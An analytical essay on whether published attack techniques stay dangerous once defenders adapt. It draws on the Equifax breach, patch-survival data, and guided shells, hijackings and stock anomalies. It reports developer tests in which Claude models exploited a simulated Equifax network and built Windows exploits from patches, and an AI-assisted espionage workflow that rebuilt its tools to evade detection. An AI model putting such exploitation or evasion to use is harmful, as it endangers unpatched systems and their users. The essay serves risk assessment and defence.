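# Do publicly known attack techniques stay dangerous once defenders have adapted?

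## What is the argument, and what does it assume?

Much of the knowledge about how to attack computer systems is public. Researchers publish the flaws they find, software makers publish fixes, security firms write up break-ins, and the developers of artificial intelligence (AI) models collect this text as training data. Attackers, defenders and AI models can therefore all learn a documented technique, meaning a way of attacking that public sources describe. Some people worry about AI models because they hold so much of this material. Others think that because defenders have read the same material, an attack will have lost much of its value by the time a model can carry it out.

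The 2017 breach at Equifax, an American credit-reporting company, is a standard case. On 7 March 2017, a critical flaw in Apache Struts, an open-source framework for building web applications, became public, and a fix was available to everyone who used it. The US Department of Homeland Security alerted Equifax the next day, and on 9 March the company's security team emailed more than 400 people telling them to install the fix within 48 hours, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Equifax Report* (2018). Attackers began scanning Equifax's systems within two days of the disclosure and found the flaw, which Equifax's own scans missed, according to Dark Reading's *GAO Says Equifax Missed Flaws, Intrusion in Massive Breach* (2018). The breach followed in mid-May, according to the company's account in Fortune (2017). It exposed the personal information of at least 145.5 million people,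 according to *Data Protection* (2018), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO).

Years later, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tested whether an AI could exploit the same flaw. It built a simulated network modelled on the Equifax breach and gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken, only standard open-source tools. The model identified the Struts application, recalled the flaw without a prompt or a database search, wrote a working attack and copied out the data. An older model, Sonnet 3.5, never found the target machines. The security technologist Bruce Schneier thought the result important enough to republish, and in *AIs are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Internet Vulnerabilities* (Schneier, 2026) he expects automatic exploitation to change the field. But Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in only 2 of 5 trials, and without a specialised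 toolkit it made no real progress on 5 of the 9 simulated networks that Anthropic tried. Nobody was defending the simulated Equifax network, and its designers had left the flaw open on purpose, so the trial measured what a model can do to an unrepaired system. Most of the disagreement is about how many such systems remain.

### Flaws, exploits and patches

A vulnerability is a flaw in a system that an attacker can use. An exploit is a working method or program that uses a particular vulnerability. A patch is a change to the software that closes the vulnerability and stops at least one exploit from working. Exploits circulate in libraries such as Metasploit, a toolkit that professional testers and criminals both use. It held more than 2,000 exploits when *Adversarial Knapsack and Secondary Effects of Common Information for Cyber Operations* (2024) described it. However, *Does Frontier AI Strengthen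 Cyber Defense?* (2026) points out that many vulnerabilities with public exploit code are never used in a real attack, and that many real attacks use unpublished code.

A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers use before the software's maker has disclosed or repaired it. An n-day is one they use after disclosure, against owners who have not yet installed the patch. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) attributes a large fraction of real-world harm to n-days.

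Attack knowledge also varies in generality. An instance is one particular flaw or message, such as the Struts flaw of March 2017 or a single fraudulent email. A technique is a repeatable method of attack, such as sending a server a request that it wrongly runs as a command. A class is a general kind of weakness, in this example the failure to keep data separate from instructions. MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used database for classifying real intrusions, works mostly at the level of techniques. A patch normally removes only an instance, while a model trained on a thousand write-ups has probably learned the technique as well, and this mismatch creates a problem for the argument later on.

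### Why coverage matters

Coverage is the range of situations and methods included in a model's training. It is distinct from the model's ability to handle situations and methods outside that range. The distinction matters because current models seem to need far more examples than people do. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, says in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ilya Sutskever* that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". According to a summary in Calcalist, an Israeli business newspaper, he holds that people learn from far fewer examples even in coding. This is an experienced researcher's judgement, given without a measurement. It is consistent with *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, in which Lohn (2025) expects that AI should become competent sooner at common security tasks, where human practitioners have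 left plenty of data, than at rare ones that require originality. There is necessarily little data on new attack tactics.

If a model is weak outside its training data, it should be weak at inventing attacks, which could reassure someone worried about misuse.

The reply is that an AI model may not have to invent new attacks. Simple attacks have often worked, as Lohn observes, and defences would have to improve before that changed. Lohn also notes that no human is an expert in every sub-field of security, from reverse engineering to web interfaces, whereas a sufficiently advanced AI could draw connections across them. A model that knew every published attack reasonably well might threaten a large number of victims with hardly any generalisation. The Equifax simulation looks like a small example of this, since Anthropic says the model succeeded by recognising a known vulnerability and reproducing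 an existing exploit.

### The five premises

The argument from publicity answers that reply. On this view, coverage can substitute for generalisation, but it is worth less than the reply implies.

1. What is public reaches defenders too.
2. Defenders act on it.
3. Their defences also stop close variants of the published attack.
4. The attacks that matter are attacks on adaptive targets.
5. A model that relies on coverage cannot cheaply supply novelty.

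Conclusion: coverage buys less danger than it seems to.

If defenders learn of a technique, respond to it, and do so broadly enough, the technique decays, meaning that it achieves less over time. This decay matters only if the last two premises also hold. Otherwise, it might happen only where little is at stake, or a model might get around it by producing a new technique.

The safest of the five premises is that public material reaches defenders. *Cyber Autonomy* (2020) compares public records of flaws to a double-edged sword because they feed security tools and emergency response teams but also help criminals write exploits. The premise fails for techniques that attackers keep to themselves, but this weakens the argument less than one might expect, because a model trained on public text has not seen those techniques either. A more serious problem is that attackers can sometimes use public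 information before defenders do. For example, they can compare a program before and after a patch to find the flaw it fixed. Earlier research cited in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* found that disclosures and patches both raise the frequency of attacks in the short run, so publicity seems to make a flaw more dangerous at first and less dangerous later.

Premise 2 failed at Equifax. The warning arrived within a day and a patch was available, but the vulnerable system was still unpatched when the attackers broke in more than two months later. *Adversarial Knapsack and Secondary Effects of Common Information for Cyber Operations* assumes for its model that installing a patch takes ten to a hundred times less work than developing an exploit or a patch, which would give defenders good reason to act. But that ratio compares writing one exploit with installing one patch. Owners have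 to install the patch on every system they run, while an attacker writes the exploit once and copies it. Where defenders do not act, the technique remains fully effective, however well known it is, and an AI model that has memorised it does not need to devise anything new.

Premise 3 is about what a defence blocks. A variant is a changed form of a documented attack that keeps its principle but evades a defence built for the original. In its September threat report, Anthropic (2026) describes the traditional pattern in cyber espionage, in which a group uses its custom tools until defenders learn to detect and block them. A Russian espionage operation that the company tracks as GTG-20006 instead set up an AI-assisted workflow that rebuilt and redeployed its tools whenever security products caught them. Defenders responded, but they stopped only the previous version. If such rebuilding generally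 takes little effort, decay removes particular versions of an attack but leaves the technique nearly intact. Some defences block more than particular versions. Xiao and colleagues recommend programming languages that rule out common memory errors, along with protections that retire entire classes of exploit. A small change to the attack should achieve little against these defences.

An adaptive target is one whose owner or guardian can learn of a technique and change the target in time to stop it. A large company's web server qualifies, at least in theory, but a device whose maker no longer issues patches does not, and neither does an encrypted message that an eavesdropper has already recorded. The human body changes too slowly to count for most purposes. Industrial control systems and medical devices fall in between, because their owners can often install repairs only in fixed maintenance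 windows. Where premise 4 fails because a target cannot adapt, defenders' knowledge of the literature gives that target no protection. The premise is also partly a judgement about which harms matter, and counting patched servers cannot settle that judgement.

Premise 5 is now the most outdated. It was plausible for a model like Sonnet 4.5, but the more capable Claude Mythos Preview is harder to fit in. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic originally measured that model by having it search for new zero-days. Xiao and colleagues also gave it 21 flaws in the core of Microsoft Windows, all from after the end of its training data. Working from the patches and Microsoft's short public notices, it built complete exploits for eight, at an average cost of about $2,000. These are a developer's tests of its own model, and writing the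 exploit is only one step in a real attack. Still, the model could not have memorised those exploits. It presumably knew the techniques and classes of flaw from training, and the patch supplied the new instance. Whether to call that coverage or novelty is partly a matter of definition, and it hardly matters for the argument. An attacker who can turn a fresh patch into an exploit in hours does not depend on old write-ups, so defenders gain little protection when those write-ups become less useful.

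### A strong conclusion and a weak one

"Less danger than it seems" can mean that known techniques are harmless (the strong reading) or only that they are less dangerous than their number suggests (the weak reading). People easily shift between the two readings, which need very different support.

The strong conclusion holds only if defenders hear about a technique, act on it and generalise from it on practically every target that matters. Equifax is enough to refute it as a universal claim. It is weak even as an approximation, because attempts take little effort and attackers can make up for a low success rate by making many of them. Suppose a technique that once worked on every system of some type now works on one in a hundred. An attacker who can try 10,000 such systems still gets into about 100 of them, so the technique is far from harmless.

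The same example is consistent with the weak conclusion, which claims only a tendency, because the attacker would once have had all 10,000. Lohn's survey supports such a tendency with the observation that one or a few simple defensive changes can often disable an offensive tool or technique. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) adds indirect support. It sorts a year of real AI-assisted attacks by technique and questions whether the breadth of an attacker's techniques is a good guide to the risk that attacker poses. If breadth is a poor guide for people who use AI, the number of attacks a model can recite is probably a poor guide too.

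Even the weak conclusion needs care about cause and effect. *Attributing Hacks* (2016), a statistical study of website break-ins, starts from the observation that skilled hackers keep an exploit private while there are many vulnerable sites, and sell or publish it once few are left. A public exploit may therefore be worth little mainly because its discoverer had already used it up, and only slightly because defenders read the publication. After publication, the exploit goes into popular attack kits and less skilled people try it on the remaining sites. The larger number of attackers often makes up for the smaller number of targets, which produces a second wave of break-ins. A technique can therefore become less valuable to each attacker while the total harm it does increases.

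### The practitioner's version

*AI Offense is Not Noclip Mode*, an essay from the security consultancy TrustedSec, comes close to the weak conclusion from the defender's side. (Noclip is a video-game cheat that lets a player walk through walls.) "Known attack paths generally have controls built around them", the essay says, and effort alone does not get a model past those controls. A stolen password is not enough to get through a login that also requires a physical security key, however well written the email that obtained it. An attacker also has to be able to reach the vulnerable part of a system, and many serious flaws can be reached only after logging in or from an internal network.

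The essay then qualifies much of this reassurance, because almost no organisation is equally well defended everywhere. Organisations have some fifteen years of overlapping products, exceptions and half-finished installations, with a protection that blocks attacks in one department but only logs them in another. AI makes it easy to keep testing these defences for gaps long after a human attacker would have given up. TrustedSec accepts that AI can also help find new flaws, and cites a previously unknown WordPress flaw that a researcher found with a model's help, but it expects most of the near-term risk to come from persistent use of well-understood attacks.

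TrustedSec sells security work, and the essay offers professional judgement without counts of how often controls hold or fail. It makes premise 2 more realistic by describing defenders who do act, but unevenly within a single organisation. A model with broad coverage finds few openings in a hardened target, one whose owner has repaired the known weaknesses and enforces the protective settings throughout. Where defences are patchy, the model needs only one gap and can keep looking for it with very little effort.

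## How quickly does a published software flaw lose its value to attackers?

Repair records let us test fairly directly premise 2, that defenders act on what they learn. Companies that scan networks for known vulnerabilities log when a flaw first shows up on a machine and when it disappears, so researchers can count how many machines are still open to attack a week, a month or a year after a warning.

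Most published flaws are of no value to attackers. By the end of 2025, attackers had used only about 1% of the flaws published that year, according to VulnCheck (2026), a company that tracks exploitation. The best-known list of flaws that attackers do use is the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) maintains. In February 2026 it held 1,517 of the roughly 315,000 flaws ever published, according to Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026). Defenders can see from a listing that attacks are already happening, so owners should be more likely to repair these flaws promptly than any others.

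### A simple model of decay

Suppose that N systems within an attacker's reach have the flaw on the day of the warning. Let s(t) be the share of them still unrepaired t days later, which is the survival curve, and let p be the chance that an attempt on an unrepaired system succeeds. An attacker who tries every system once on day t can expect

successes = N × s(t) × p

A convenient shape for the survival curve is

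s(t) = f + (1 − f) × 2^(−t/h)

Here f is the floor, the share of systems that never get repaired, and h is the half-life, the time it takes to repair half of the remaining repairable systems. The curve starts at 100%, falls quickly and flattens out at f.

Data from Qualys, which sells scanning and repair software, can supply values for these letters. The company analysed 527 million records of KEV flaws on its customers' machines from November 2024 to October 2025. Each record, called an "opening" below, covers one flaw on one machine.

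Of these openings, 35% remained 28 days after CISA's listing and 9% after a year. If 9% is the floor, fitting the curve to the day-28 figure gives 2^(−28/h) = (0.35 − 0.09) / 0.91 = 0.286, or a half-life of about 15.5 days. With N = 100,000, about 35,000 systems remain at day 28, 10,600 at day 90 and 9,000 after a year.

These numbers are an illustration, and the fuller data show where it goes wrong.

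| Days after listing | Model: systems unrepaired | Qualys data, scaled to 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 85,800 |
| 7 | 75,500 | 68,100 |
| 28 | 35,000 | 35,000 |
| 91 | 10,600 | 20,600 |
| 182 | 9,000 | 13,400 |
| 364 | 9,000 | 9,000 |

The model matches the data at days 28 and 364 because it was fitted to those two figures. At three months, it predicts only half the number of unrepaired systems actually observed. A single half-life is too simple because repairs slowed. The unrepaired share, minus the 9% floor, halved about every 18 days in the first month but only about every 54 days in the next two. Owners repair the easy machines first. The machines left after a month more often have no clear owner, run old software or allow changes only at fixed times.

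In the main body of the same report, the calendar-year curve shows only about 12% of critical KEV flaws still open at day 90, which is much closer to the model. Qualys expects results to differ slightly between its two reporting windows, but a two-month shift seems too small to explain a gap this large. The three-month figure is therefore uncertain by a factor of nearly two.

The share still open after a year also varied. It was 18% in the 2021–22 reporting year, fell to 7% and then 5%, and then rose to 9%. These figures are slightly too low because flaws that CISA listed late in a reporting year were observed for less than a year. The data also come from organisations that pay someone to scan their machines, so the true share across all organisations is probably higher.

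The speed of repair varies widely from flaw to flaw. The average organisation affected by Follina, a 2022 Windows flaw, had about 400 vulnerable machines at the start and about 15, or 4%, a year later. For a flaw in the file-compression program WinRAR, roughly 15% of the initially vulnerable machines were still vulnerable after a year. Organisations took 263 days on average to repair a flaw in Cisco's IOS XE network software. An attacker who can choose among many documented flaws will choose those that are repaired slowly, and so will do better than the average repair speed would suggest.

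The floor also matters more than the half-life over a full year. In the model, the average system spends f × 364 + (1 − f) × h / ln 2 days unrepaired. That is about 53 days, of which about 33 come from the floor and 20 from the decaying part. Halving the floor would remove about 15 of those days, compared with about 10 for halving the half-life.

### Small and large attackers

If p is 0.2 and attackers pick systems blindly, one who can try 50 systems a month can expect 3.5 successes a month at the day-28 rate and 0.9 at the one-year rate. One who can try 5,000 can expect 350 and 90. Both lose about three quarters of their successes, but the larger attacker can still expect to break into about three systems a day.

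The comparison changes if attackers can scan for unrepaired systems beforehand, as the Equifax attackers did, because they then waste no attempts on repaired ones. The decay hardly affects the small attacker, who at 50 systems a month would need 15 years to get through the 9,000 left after a year. The large attacker, at 5,000 a month, would run out in less than two months. With good scanning, decay therefore mainly limits attackers who were already running out of targets.

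Both versions assume that attackers want every system they can get, but they leave many exposed systems alone. An unrepaired system may also be safe for now because a firewall blocks the attack or the vulnerable service is switched off. Such protections lower p without changing the survival curve.

### When exploits take time to appear

In the model so far, attackers have a working exploit on the first day. Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, drop that assumption. They multiply the share of systems still unpatched, which falls over time, by the probability that an exploit exists, which rises. The product is the share of systems that somebody could attack.

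The unpatched share depends on two delays. The software's maker has to write a patch, which takes about 10 days in half of the cases and far longer in some. (Lohn and Jackson fit a Weibull distribution with shape 0.57 and scale 18.2 days.) Owners then have to install it, and the model assumes that half of them have done so after about 100 days. For exploits, the model uses a curve fitted to a public exploit database:

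probability that an exploit exists = 0.135 × t^0.349 × e^(−0.00079t)

This gives about 13% after one day, 52% after 55 days and 79% after a year. A private exploit developer's records show a similar timeline.

With these inputs, the exploitable share peaks at 41% on day 55, then declines slowly to 8.5% after a year. A flaw is therefore most useful to attackers almost two months after its disclosure. This result covers only the 22% of flaws disclosed before a patch was available. Owners can start patching the other 78% as soon as they are disclosed, so the peak for those should be lower. Lohn and Jackson warn against treating the output as a precise projection.

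Lohn and Jackson's most outdated input is the exploit delay. Claude Mythos Preview built eight Windows exploits from patches and short notices, which suggests that a capable model can remove much of that delay, at least for some flaws. Lohn and Jackson considered a hypothetical in which every flaw had an exploit immediately, so the exploitable share equaled the unpatched share. With their other inputs unchanged, the exploitable share would rise from 41% to about 78% at day 55, but only from 8.5% to about 11% at one year.

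Organizations seem to install patches faster now, at least for the most urgent flaws. The 100-day assumption comes from a 2015 study, while half of the vulnerable instances in the Qualys data were fixed within about 16 days of the flaw being added to CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) list. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because CISA may list a flaw long after its disclosure and KEV flaws get priority over ordinary ones.

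In the 2022 model, the exploitable share also keeps falling toward zero, dropping below 1% before the end of the second year. The measured share had almost stopped falling after one year, at 9%. The model therefore probably understates the risk both early and late in a flaw's life. Its main practical finding still holds: installing patches five times faster reduces exposure more than writing them instantly, because installation is the slowest stage.

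### Nine days or forty-three?

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) gives much worse repair figures. Almost a hundred contributors, including Qualys, supplied its data, and it covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). Organisations fully repaired only 26% of KEV flaws, down from 38% a year earlier, and the median time to full repair rose from 32 days to 43. Yet Qualys reports a median of 9 days from detection to closure for the same period, unchanged from the year before.

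The figures measure different things:

| Figure | What it counts | Clock starts at | Cases included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 days (Qualys) | One flaw on one machine | First detection | Closed openings only |
| 13 days (Qualys) | One flaw on one machine | CISA listing | Closed openings only |
| 35% open at day 28 (Qualys) | One flaw on one machine | CISA listing | All openings |
| 43 days (Verizon) | Apparently, one flaw across an organisation | Detection | Apparently, fully repaired flaws only |
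| 26% fully repaired (Verizon) | Apparently, one flaw across an organisation | No clock | All KEV flaws found |

CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point* quotes the report's wording, which counts the 43 days from detection. It is an inference that this median covers only fully repaired flaws. If only 26% of flaws are ever fully repaired, a median over all flaws would not exist.

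A company that repairs half of its affected machines by day 9 and the last one on day 43 would fit both medians. The gap between a high closure rate and a low rate of full repair has the same explanation. Qualys's customers closed 91% of their openings. If each machine had an independent 91% chance of repair, a company with 14 affected machines would fully repair only about 27% of its flaws. Real repairs are not independent, but the calculation shows that both results can be true. Verizon's figure matters more to an attacker who needs one way into a particular company, and the survival curve matters more to one who wants as many machines as possible.

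Both sources show that 2025 was worse than 2024. The share of openings still there at day 28 rose from 27% to 35%. The workload also grew. The median organisation had 16 KEV flaws to repair, up from 11, according to CyberScoop, and the number of openings in the Qualys data grew by 78%. Alex Pinto, the lead author of Verizon's report, says of patching that "we have reached the speed of light", according to IT Brew's *By the numbers*.

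Data from Qualys give some support for a limit of this kind. A week after detection, between 58% and 63% of openings remained in each of the four years it studied. Qualys, which sells automated repair, concludes that only automated repair can help. Its steady 9-day median is weaker evidence that defenders kept up their pace, because it counts only closed openings and would also hold steady if organisations repaired the easy machines and let the difficult ones pile up. Some of the growth in records also reflects wider scanning, so the mix of machines may have changed.

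Overload among defenders is still the most plausible explanation. It complicates premise 2, which treats each technique separately, as if defenders respond to it once they hear of it. Published flaws compete for the same staff and maintenance windows, so when more of them need urgent repair, each one keeps its value to attackers for longer, even if defenders work as hard as before.

Exploiting software flaws was also the most common way into organisations in the Verizon data. It accounted for 31% of breaches with a known entry route, compared with 13% for stolen or misused credentials. That share can rise just because other routes decline. It also includes zero-days, so it doesn't measure how much damage came from flaws that were already public.

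### Attacks that begin before the patch

All the curves above start from a public event, but attackers often start earlier. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), the annual report of Google's incident-response firm Mandiant, estimates that the mean time to exploit was −7 days in 2025, meaning that exploitation began on average a week before the patch. The mean was 63 days in 2018 and −1 day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

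The mean can be negative even when most exploited flaws are not zero-days. Attackers used one Windows flaw 182 days before its disclosure. Averaging that case with 25 flaws first attacked a week after disclosure would still give a negative mean.

VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) covers 884 flaws first known to be exploited in 2025. For 29% of them, attacks began on or before the day the flaw received its public entry, up from 24% in 2024. Some of the same-day cases were not true zero-days. The share fell to 23% in the first half of 2026 (Garrity, 2026, *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*). So roughly three quarters of newly exploited flaws became public before anyone recorded an attack.

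It is less clear whether attacks on published flaws are getting faster. The median time between a flaw's publication and its addition to VulnCheck's own list of exploited flaws fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. But the number of flaws added within 31 days stayed at about 200, in line with the two previous years. Rapid7 (2026), another security company, counted 146 newly disclosed serious flaws with confirmed exploitation in 2025, up from 71. These measures depend on when somebody notices and reports an attack, and VulnCheck began adding evidence from its own decoy machines in October 2025, which may account for part of the drop in the median. A median of 80 days does not fit the claim in Verizon's announcement, quoted by IT Brew, that AI is shrinking the defenders' window from months to "mere hours", though that may be true of the fastest attackers.

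Attacks that begin before a patch exists weaken premise 2 because defenders have nothing to install. When the patch arrives, attackers already have a working exploit, so the slow climb in the 2022 model disappears and nearly every unpatched system is exploitable from the start. In 2025, for example, at least two groups used a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint as a zero-day, and three more used it after the patches came out, Help Net Security reports.

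Installing the patch may not undo the damage. Kutscher describes BRICKSTORM, a program that intruders install on network devices to keep hidden access. It can survive standard clean-up and remain for nearly 400 days. In a survival curve, such a device counts as repaired once the original flaw is gone, even if BRICKSTORM is still on it.

However, these zero-day attacks are weak evidence that *published* flaws keep their value, because they used flaws that had not yet been publicly documented. They mainly show that some harm happens before publication can help anyone.

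Flaws that attackers start exploiting late are a more direct problem for the argument. Only 47.7% of the flaws that VulnCheck added to its list in 2025 had identifiers from that year. Most of the others had probably been public for months or years before anyone saw an attack, and owners had little reason to hurry during that time. Many of these flaws may never trigger an official warning, since CISA added only 245 flaws to its catalogue in 2025, compared with VulnCheck's 884. A model with broad coverage could draw on an old write-up of such a flaw while many owners have yet to repair it.

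## Where outside software have known techniques stopped working?

Published software flaws remain somewhat useful to attackers for years because thousands of separate owners have to repair them, one machine at a time. Defenders in war, aviation and finance have sometimes done much better. Their successes are the best support for the argument that publicizing an attack technique makes it less dangerous, although publicity contributed less to those successes than the argument assumes.

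### Guided shells in Ukraine

The Excalibur is an American 155 mm artillery shell that steers itself to a set of coordinates. It works out its position from GPS signals and an on-board motion sensor, and it should land within 10 metres of the target, according to the Pentagon's operational testing office, DOT&E. But GPS signals are weak by the time they reach the ground. A transmitter near the target can drown them out (jamming) or imitate them (spoofing), and the shell then drifts off course.

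Ukrainian researchers collected data on nearly 3,000 of these shells fired on three fronts between December 2022 and August 2023. The share that hit fell from 55% in January to 6% in August, according to New York Times figures cited by Kyiv Post. The Times had seen one confidential Ukrainian report and heard a description of another (its article in The Japan Times, 2024). The Washington Post obtained Ukrainian assessments with similar figures, over 50% in early 2023 and under 10% some months later (reprinted in the Sun Journal).

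In congressional testimony, Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, reports a faster decline, with the hit rate falling from 70% to 6% in six weeks (*Statement of Dr. Daniel Patt*, 2024). He credits his Ukrainian examples to Jack Watling, a land-warfare specialist at the Royal United Services Institute in London. At a constant rate of decline, the hit rate would have halved every 12 days, while the Ukrainian data suggest it halved every nine or ten weeks. Both could be right if shells failed quickly wherever jammers arrived but jammers took months to spread along the front.

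The Ukrainian data are rough. Crews fired far fewer shells late in the period, and nobody observed where many of them landed. The reported cost of a hit rose about sixfold, from $300,000 to $1.9 million, while the hit rate fell about ninefold, although the two factors should match if the price per shell stayed constant. Jamming may not explain the whole decline, since some guided shells that do not rely on GPS also became less accurate, for reasons the Sun Journal account does not establish. Kyiv Post suggests that crews in a hurry may have skipped some of the shell's time-consuming programming.

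Some GPS-guided weapons kept working. Nearly 90% of the GBU-39 bombs that Ukrainian aircraft dropped hit their targets, according to the same Ukrainian assessments. A version launched from the ground by rocket did badly, even though it uses the same guidance system, as The War Zone's *Ground Launched Small Diameter Bomb Headed To Ukraine For Its Second Try* notes.

Some losses of effectiveness were also temporary. Ukraine began using JDAMs, guidance kits that turn ordinary bombs into GPS-guided ones, in February 2023, and their hit rate dropped within weeks. The makers delivered a version more resistant to jamming in May. Russia stepped up its jamming over the summer, and the hit rate fell to a low in July, but it stayed above 60% for much of the year.

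### Hijacked airliners

Before 11 September 2001, American flight crews learned to give hijackers what they asked for, land the aircraft and leave the rest to the police or the military. The 9/11 Commission traces this "Common Strategy" to decades of experience with scores of hijackings, in which waiting usually led to a peaceful end. The strategy assumed that hijackers wanted to negotiate and, as one official put it, that "suicide wasn't in the game plan". The September 11 hijackers relied on that assumption, announcing on two of the aircraft that they were returning to the airport and that everyone should stay quiet or remain seated.

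The deception failed on United Airlines Flight 93. After hijackers seized the aircraft at 9:28, passengers and crew phoned people on the ground, and during at least five of the calls they learned that other aircraft had struck the World Trade Center. One caller said they voted on whether to fight back. They rushed the cockpit at 9:57, 29 minutes after the takeover, and kept attacking until the hijackers crashed the aircraft into a field in Pennsylvania, about 20 minutes' flying time from Washington. Everyone on board died, so the defence saved only the people at the intended target, which the Commission believes was the Capitol or the White House.

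This is one flight, and it differed from the others in ways that helped the passengers. It departed late, which gave them time to hear the news, and it carried four hijackers instead of five. But it is unusually clear why the technique stopped working. The passengers had no new equipment, but they had learned that compliance would probably kill them, so they no longer had a reason to comply.

Physical protection took longer. Congress ordered stronger cockpit doors on 16 November 2001, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and the agency required airlines to fit doors that resist intruders and bullets by 9 April 2003. The FAA told Flight International that about 10,000 aircraft worldwide had them by that date. Business Travel News' *FAA Issues Cockpit Door Mandates* gives the agency's original estimate as $12,000 to $17,000 per door, including installation, but airlines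 ended up paying $23,000 to $55,000.

The doors would have achieved little under the old strategy. The Commission reports that when the idea came up in early 2001, the head of security at the pilots' union said he would open even a vault door if hijackers were threatening a flight attendant. The doors became useful once crews no longer planned to open them. The cockpit is still vulnerable whenever a pilot has to leave it in flight. Cleared to Dream's *Flight Deck Barriers Are Critical for Security*, a page from a pilots' campaign, criticizes the FAA for requiring a second barrier only on newly built aircraft.

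### Stock-market anomalies

Finance offers far more cases and a way to separate causes. An anomaly is a pattern in share prices that seems to let investors earn more than they should, such as a tendency for recent winners to keep rising. Academics publish these patterns, and anyone can then trade on them. An investor who uses an anomaly corresponds to the attacker. The defenders are other investors, who buy the same underpriced shares until they are no longer cheap, though they aren't trying to protect anyone.

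McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, followed 97 anomalies from 80 studies, with data up to 2013. For each anomaly, they formed a portfolio by buying the fifth of shares with the highest predicted returns and betting against the fifth with the lowest. They then compared three periods: the years the original study covered, the time from then until publication (56 months on average), and the years after publication.

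The gap makes it possible to tell two explanations apart. Researchers who test hundreds of patterns will find some that worked only by chance, and these should fail as soon as new data arrive, whether or not anyone has read the paper. If investors learn from the paper, there should be a further fall after it appears. The regression is

monthly return = a + b₁ × (1 if in the gap) + b₂ × (1 if after publication) + error

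where *a* is a separate constant for each anomaly, so that each is compared with its own past. McLean and Pontiff estimate b₁ at −0.150 percentage points and b₂ at −0.337. The average return in the original samples was 0.582% a month, so returns were 26% lower in the gap and 58% lower after publication. (The simple averages, 0.402% and 0.264%, give slightly different falls of 31% and 55%.) Subtracting 26 from 58 leaves 32% of the original return as the estimated effect of publication. That is a cautious estimate, because drafts went online about a year before the journal version on average, and early readers may have caused part of the fall in the gap.

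Other evidence points to investors who read the research. After publication, people trade the affected shares more and bet more heavily against those the research predicts will do badly. However, the numbers depend on the sample. An earlier draft, McLean and Pontiff (2013), used 82 anomalies and found falls of only about 10% and 35%. The difference between the two falls, which is what matters here, changed less, from 25 percentage points in the draft to 32 in the later version.

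A later study, *Why and how systematic strategies decay* (Falck, Rej and Thesmar, 2021), gives more weight to chance. It examines why some anomalies lose more of their Sharpe ratio, or return per unit of risk, than others. The year of publication alone explains 30% of the variation, and each later year adds about 5 percentage points to the loss. This could be because newer anomalies attract more money or because they are more often flukes. But the other important predictors, such as the number of steps needed to calculate the signal, indicate overfitting, where researchers tune a pattern too closely to past data.

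This does not refute the 32% estimate. If publication reduced every anomaly's return by the same proportion, the average would fall, but publication would explain none of the differences Falck and colleagues studied. Their result is still a reason for caution when measuring decay from published claims, because a technique that never worked as well as its discoverers believed will also seem to decline.

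### Conditions for fast decay

The successful defences suggest four conditions:

1. Defenders can see the attack or learn how it works.
2. The people who could stop it have a strong interest in doing so.
3. They have a countermeasure that costs little compared with what it saves.
4. They can apply that countermeasure to nearly every target within the attacker's reach.

Three successes cannot prove that all four conditions are necessary, but differences within the cases provide some evidence, the best of which concerns cost. McLean and Pontiff found that returns held up better after publication when an anomaly involved shares that are hard to trade or unusually volatile, where correcting the price is expensive and risky, even though everyone could read those papers too. In Ukraine, one jammer could protect everything near it from many shells, each of which cost the other side on the order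 of $100,000.

A defence also has to reach enough of the targets. Regulators could order the same door for a whole fleet and set a deadline, but nobody can order every owner of a vulnerable server to repair it, and the survival curve for software flaws flattens out well above zero. Russia only had to jam the areas around valuable targets, because those targets stay in known places. It set up jammers around headquarters and command centres, according to Online.UA's *Russia's army adaptes to Western weapons on battlefield in Ukraine*.

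The second condition often fails in software. The people whose data leaked from Equifax had good reason to want the flaw repaired, but they couldn't repair it themselves. By contrast, the passengers on United 93, like soldiers under artillery fire, were both at risk and able to act.

The first condition poses a problem for the argument from publicity, because defenders seem mostly to have responded to attacks rather than to publication. GPS guidance and jamming had both been public knowledge for years before the war, yet more than half of the Excalibur shells were still hitting in January 2023. Russia adapted after the shells began landing on its troops. In aviation, the 9/11 Commission records that American air defence planners had identified the use of aircraft as weapons in the late 1990s and run exercises against it, but assumed that the aircraft would come from abroad. The doors and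 the change of strategy came after the attack. Publication itself seems to have triggered the response only in finance, probably because readers could make money by acting on it.

Defenders may therefore do little about a documented technique until somebody uses it against them, as with the software flaws that attackers first exploit long after publication. If so, the amount published about a technique is a poor measure of how much less effective it has become.

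Finance also differs from the other cases because investors who trade on an anomaly use it up, as their purchases push the price towards its correct level. This limits the comparison with software, where breaking into one server does not repair others.

### What attackers and traders did next

After losing a technique, attackers could use an older one instead of inventing a new principle. The next well-known attempt on an American airliner after the September attacks came in December 2001, when Richard Reid tried to set off explosives hidden in his shoe and passengers and crew overpowered him. Bombs on aircraft were the older danger, and according to the Commission, airport security before September 2001 had treated sabotage without suicide as the main threat.

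Investors could look for another anomaly, usually by sorting shares by a different characteristic, which is a familiar method. This worked less well over time if Falck and colleagues are right that more recently published anomalies lose more of their performance. The returns that survived publication tended to be in shares that are expensive to trade, so trading costs would take part of the apparent profit.

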